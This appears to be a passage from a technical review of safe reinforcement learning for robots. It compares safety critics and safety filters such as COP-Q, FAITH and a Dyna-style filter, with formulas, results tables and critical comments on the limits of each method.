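Here ζ is the error in measuring the recent failure rate, Δ is the average overestimate, k is the largest allowed change in the policy, and A is the most that the new policy can change the predicted risk in any state. Overestimation lowers the bound and a large policy change raises it. With γ = 0.99 and k = A = 0.01, the last term is about 14, although a probability can't exceed 1. Δ would have to be about 0.14 to cancel it, so the bound is informative only if the policy changes very slowly or the critic is very pessimistic.

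In five simulated robot domains covering navigation, manipulation and walking, the method had up to 50 per cent fewer failures during training than earlier safe exploration methods, and its task performance was competitive.

### Reducing the price of caution: COP-Q

Later experiments show that high cost estimates can greatly reduce reward. In Li and colleagues' tests on difficult navigation tasks, two methods that estimated cost conservatively incurred almost none of the 10 units of cost allowed per episode, but reached far fewer goals than COP-Q.

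COP-Q reduces this excess caution by considering errors in the reward and safety estimates together. Three critics each predict both values. If critics that overestimate safety tend to underestimate reward, the two estimates are unlikely to be too high at the same time, so making a full cautious deduction from each is excessive. COP-Q keeps the full deduction for safety and adjusts the one for reward.

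In the tests where a fall ended the episode, the safety value was higher for safer behaviour and both objectives had equal weight. If m is the average of the three predictions, σ their standard deviation and ρ the correlation between the reward and safety predictions, the estimates were

safety: m_S − 0.71σ_S

reward: m_R − 0.71σ_R [ ρ + √(1 − ρ²) ]

With no correlation, the agent deducts 0.71 standard deviations from both value estimates. On the simulated humanoid, the largest robot tested, the correlation ρ averaged −0.41 during training, so the agent deducted only 0.36 standard deviations from the reward estimate. The agent uses these estimates to train its critics and its policy, but it doesn't check or block actions when it acts. For tasks with a limit on average cost, it adds a Lagrange multiplier.

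The table gives the number of falls in 1,000 test episodes, averaged over ten training runs. The three baselines are variants of soft actor-critic that handle uncertainty in other ways.

| Robot | COP-Q | Range of the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one leg | 7 | 16–253 |
| Walker, two legs | 13 | 19–88 |
| Ant, four legs | 23 | 21–31 |
| Humanoid | 31 | 912–970 |

The improvement on the humanoid is striking, but the safety value in this test included forward speed as well as survival, while the task value contained only energy use. When Li and colleagues moved speed to the task value, COP-Q was no safer than the baseline that estimated the two values independently, and training on the hopper and humanoid became unstable. Falls were then so rare that the critics' safety estimates hardly differed, which made the correlation hard to measure. Safety critics that learn only from failures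 usually have this problem. COP-Q has no safety guarantee, and its cautious estimates depend on the disagreement among just three critics.

### A safety filter for any task policy

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, designed a safety critic that engineers can attach to different task policies. It predicts a discounted sum of safety rewards, where higher is safer. The agent earns up to 1 per step for staying away from danger. If it enters an unsafe state after step t of the episode, it receives

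−1 / [γᵗ(1 − γ)]

The penalty grows with t to offset discounting. If harm is unavoidable and arrives after N more steps, the agent can earn at most (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) before then. The discounted penalty is at least 1/(1 − γ), so the total is negative. If the agent can stay safe throughout the episode, the total is positive. With exact values, a threshold of 0 therefore separates safe actions from those that make harm unavoidable.

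The filter allows a proposed action if its safety value is above the threshold and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest safety value. The proof that the filter keeps the agent safe assumes deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, an action that usually earns safety rewards can have a positive value even if it sometimes leads to harm.

Sue and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car whose shortest route to the goal crossed a forbidden area. The results are averages over ten training runs.

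| Method | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 46.38 | 1.7% |
| Risk Sensitive Policy Optimization | 13.37 | 85.5% |
| Safety filter | 7.08 | 100% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 2.84 | 100% |
| Large fixed penalty | −2.10 | 100% |

The filter earned the most reward of the methods that were always safe, but it needed a threshold of 67.38 instead of 0. Sue and colleagues found this value by trying different settings. They also attached the filter to four policies trained without it, including one that acted at random. Three stayed safe in every episode, and the fourth in 98.8 per cent of episodes.

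The most complex system Sue and colleagues tested was a physical soft limb that bends when electric current heats metal coils inside it. The filter had to keep the bend within 30 degrees, although the simulator used for training had a typical error of about 15 degrees. With a threshold of 90, the filter kept the limb within the limit on a test path that would otherwise have exceeded it. At this setting the filter was very conservative, and it had only four actions available. They also warn that the agent can get stuck when the task and safety conflict strongly, because the filter's replacement actions don't take the task into account.

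### Predicting the worst moment: FAITH

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, applied a safety filter to a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Their critic predicts the worst harm at any single moment instead of the total. The designer supplies a number h(s) that is positive when the robot is inside a protected area, such as the space around a person, and negative when it is outside. The value of an action is

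Q_h(s,a) = max{ h(s), min_b Q_h(s′,b) }

If h is −0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 at successive steps, the value at the start is 0.2. A value of 0 or less means the robot can stay out of the protected area indefinitely. The value doesn't depend on how long a violation lasts, so brushing against a person and leaning on them for a minute count equally if the robot reaches equally far into the protected area.

The robot can't calculate the minimum over all combinations of joint movements, so a second network, the backup actor, learns to propose actions with low predicted harm. A third network, the filter, learns to adjust the task policy's proposals. Its training minimises

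(size of the adjustment)² + λ max(0, Q_h + margin)

The weight λ rises during training until safety dominates. If an acceptable action exists, the filter learns to make the smallest adjustment that reaches one. If none exists, it moves towards the action with the least predicted harm, so it needs no separate fallback.

With perfect training, the predicted harm of the filter's action exceeds the lowest possible value by at most the square of the largest distance between two actions, divided by λ. If each joint command ranges from −1 to 1, that squared distance is 4 for one joint and 116 for the humanoid's 29 joints. For the same λ, the guarantee is therefore 29 times weaker on the humanoid than on a system with one joint.

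The task policy learns from reward alone with the filter in place. Oh and colleagues' theorem implies that, with a perfect filter, this method would earn as much reward as the best safe policy. In an experiment on a simulated car, learning with the filter rather than without it raised the average return from 9.0 to 19.2 and the share of safe episodes from 98.4 to 100 per cent.

The next table shows results for the simulated humanoid over 4,096 episodes. The alternative filter uses a simplified model of the robot's movement, and the table shows its safest setting for each task.

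| Task | Controller | Safe episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking near protected areas | no filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| | simplified-model filter | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| | FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |
| The same after a push | no filter | 21.53% | 123 |
| | simplified-model filter | 84.52% | 116 |
| | FAITH | 85.45% | 80 |

On the walking task, FAITH kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return and had about two violations in total. A less cautious setting of the simplified filter earned almost the same return, with about 12 violations. After a push, FAITH was less than one percentage point safer than the simplified filter, a difference that could be due to chance, and its return was 31 per cent lower. The robot often avoided the protected area by falling over, which did not count as a violation.

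In the pushed episodes where every controller entered the area, FAITH's deepest intrusion averaged 0.153, compared with 0.165 to 0.175 for the simplified filter and 0.253 without a filter. Harm was measured as distance, so these figures don't measure how hard the robot would have hit someone.

The results also depended on λ. In a simple test with a moving point, cutting the maximum λ to a quarter of its value reduced the share of safe episodes from 100 per cent to almost 0. Sampling 1,025 actions instead of using the filter network took 18 times as long, and on the simulated car it was less safe.

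Zhang, Singh and colleagues state that the system has no formal guarantee because of discounting, a finite λ and learning errors. They demonstrated the system on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, which recovered its balance after a light push and fell away from the protected area after a strong one. They did not measure how often it succeeded.

### Predicting failure within the next half-second

Ju and colleagues' critic predicts only whether the robot will avoid failure for the next H steps. Each training label records whether the robot failed within that time. The update therefore never takes the lowest of several uncertain estimates, which removes one source of underestimation. The label reflects what the robot did at the time, so it can become outdated as the policy improves. The critic also does not predict harm more than H steps away.

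Five networks make the prediction, and the safety score is the average of the two most pessimistic results, or 40 per cent of them. If the networks give probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 that the robot will stay upright, the plain average is about 0.81, but the safety score is 0.60.

Instead of waiting for the score to cross a threshold, the filter limits how quickly it can fall. With the published settings, the score after the next step must be at least halfway between its current value and 0.5. A robot with a score of 0.9 may therefore drop to 0.7 but no further, and one at 0.3 must rise to at least 0.4. If an action u would leave the score short by an amount g, the filter changes it to

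u + g v / (‖v‖² + σ²/1000)

Here v is the slope of the score with respect to the action and σ is the standard deviation of the five predictions. If the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of movement and falls short by 0.1, the action moves by 0.2 units. The formula needs no search, but it assumes that the slope stays constant. That assumption is inaccurate for large corrections, so training also rewards the policy for proposing actions that need little correction.

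The largest system tested was a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Ju and colleagues trained it on flat ground, then added uneven terrain, random errors in its actions and stronger pushes. The robot succeeded more often than the same kind of agent without a filter, and than one whose learned filter covered only one step ahead. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. With 50 steps the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which reduced the return and sometimes the success rate.

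They also compared the critic with a predictor based on SafeFall, an earlier system for humanoids.

| Measure | New critic, flat ground | SafeFall, flat ground | New critic, uneven ground | SafeFall, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
| Dangers missed | 8% | 17% | 18% | 25% |
| False alarms | 7% | 2% | 6% | 1% |
| Warning before failure, in steps | 30 | 12 | 25 | 17 |

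The new critic warned earlier and missed fewer dangers but raised more false alarms. The error rates don't fit the accuracy figures. If the critic misses 8 per cent of unsafe episodes and raises an alarm in 7 per cent of safe ones, as the paper defines these rates, its accuracy must be at least 92 per cent. The earlier warnings and the higher success rate under disturbance, which is the main reason for the filter, are better evidence than the accuracy figures. Ju and colleagues have not proved the method safe or tested it on a physical robot.

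### Avoiding failures during training

The filters above still need harmful experience, in simulation or elsewhere, to learn what is dangerous. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) reduce real failures by training the filter inside a learned model of the environment. The model consists of several networks, and the agent treats disagreement between them as a sign that it can't trust their predictions. The filter has to avoid both failures and regions where the networks disagree.

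Training starts from an initial set of recorded data. The agent learns the model, trains the filter in it, and then explores the real environment with the filter in place. The new data makes the model reliable in more places, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

While it learns in the model, the filter earns 1 for every step in a safe and certain region and −1/(1 − γ) for leaving it, which ends the simulated run. If it leaves after T steps, the total is

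(1 − 2γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a value of 0 corresponds to about 69 steps before leaving, and a value of 50 to about 138. The critic's estimate can therefore give a lower bound on the expected time to failure if both the estimate and the model are accurate.

Eisele and colleagues tested the method on a cart and pole that had to reach a distant goal, and on the walking robot, which has 17 state values and six action values. Across ten training runs per task, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods, and no cart-and-pole run had more than one. These counts exclude any failures during the collection of the initial data. The method earned more reward than the other safe-learning methods on the cart and pole, and about as much as the best of them on the walker. A model-based agent without a filter earned more than it did on both tasks.

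On the walker, the return was high from the start but hardly improved, and the region the model could predict reliably grew less than on the cart and pole. Eisele and colleagues conclude that expanding this region efficiently is still a problem when states have many dimensions. A filter that treats unfamiliar states as dangerous can prevent most failures, but it may also keep the agent from finding better ways to do the task.
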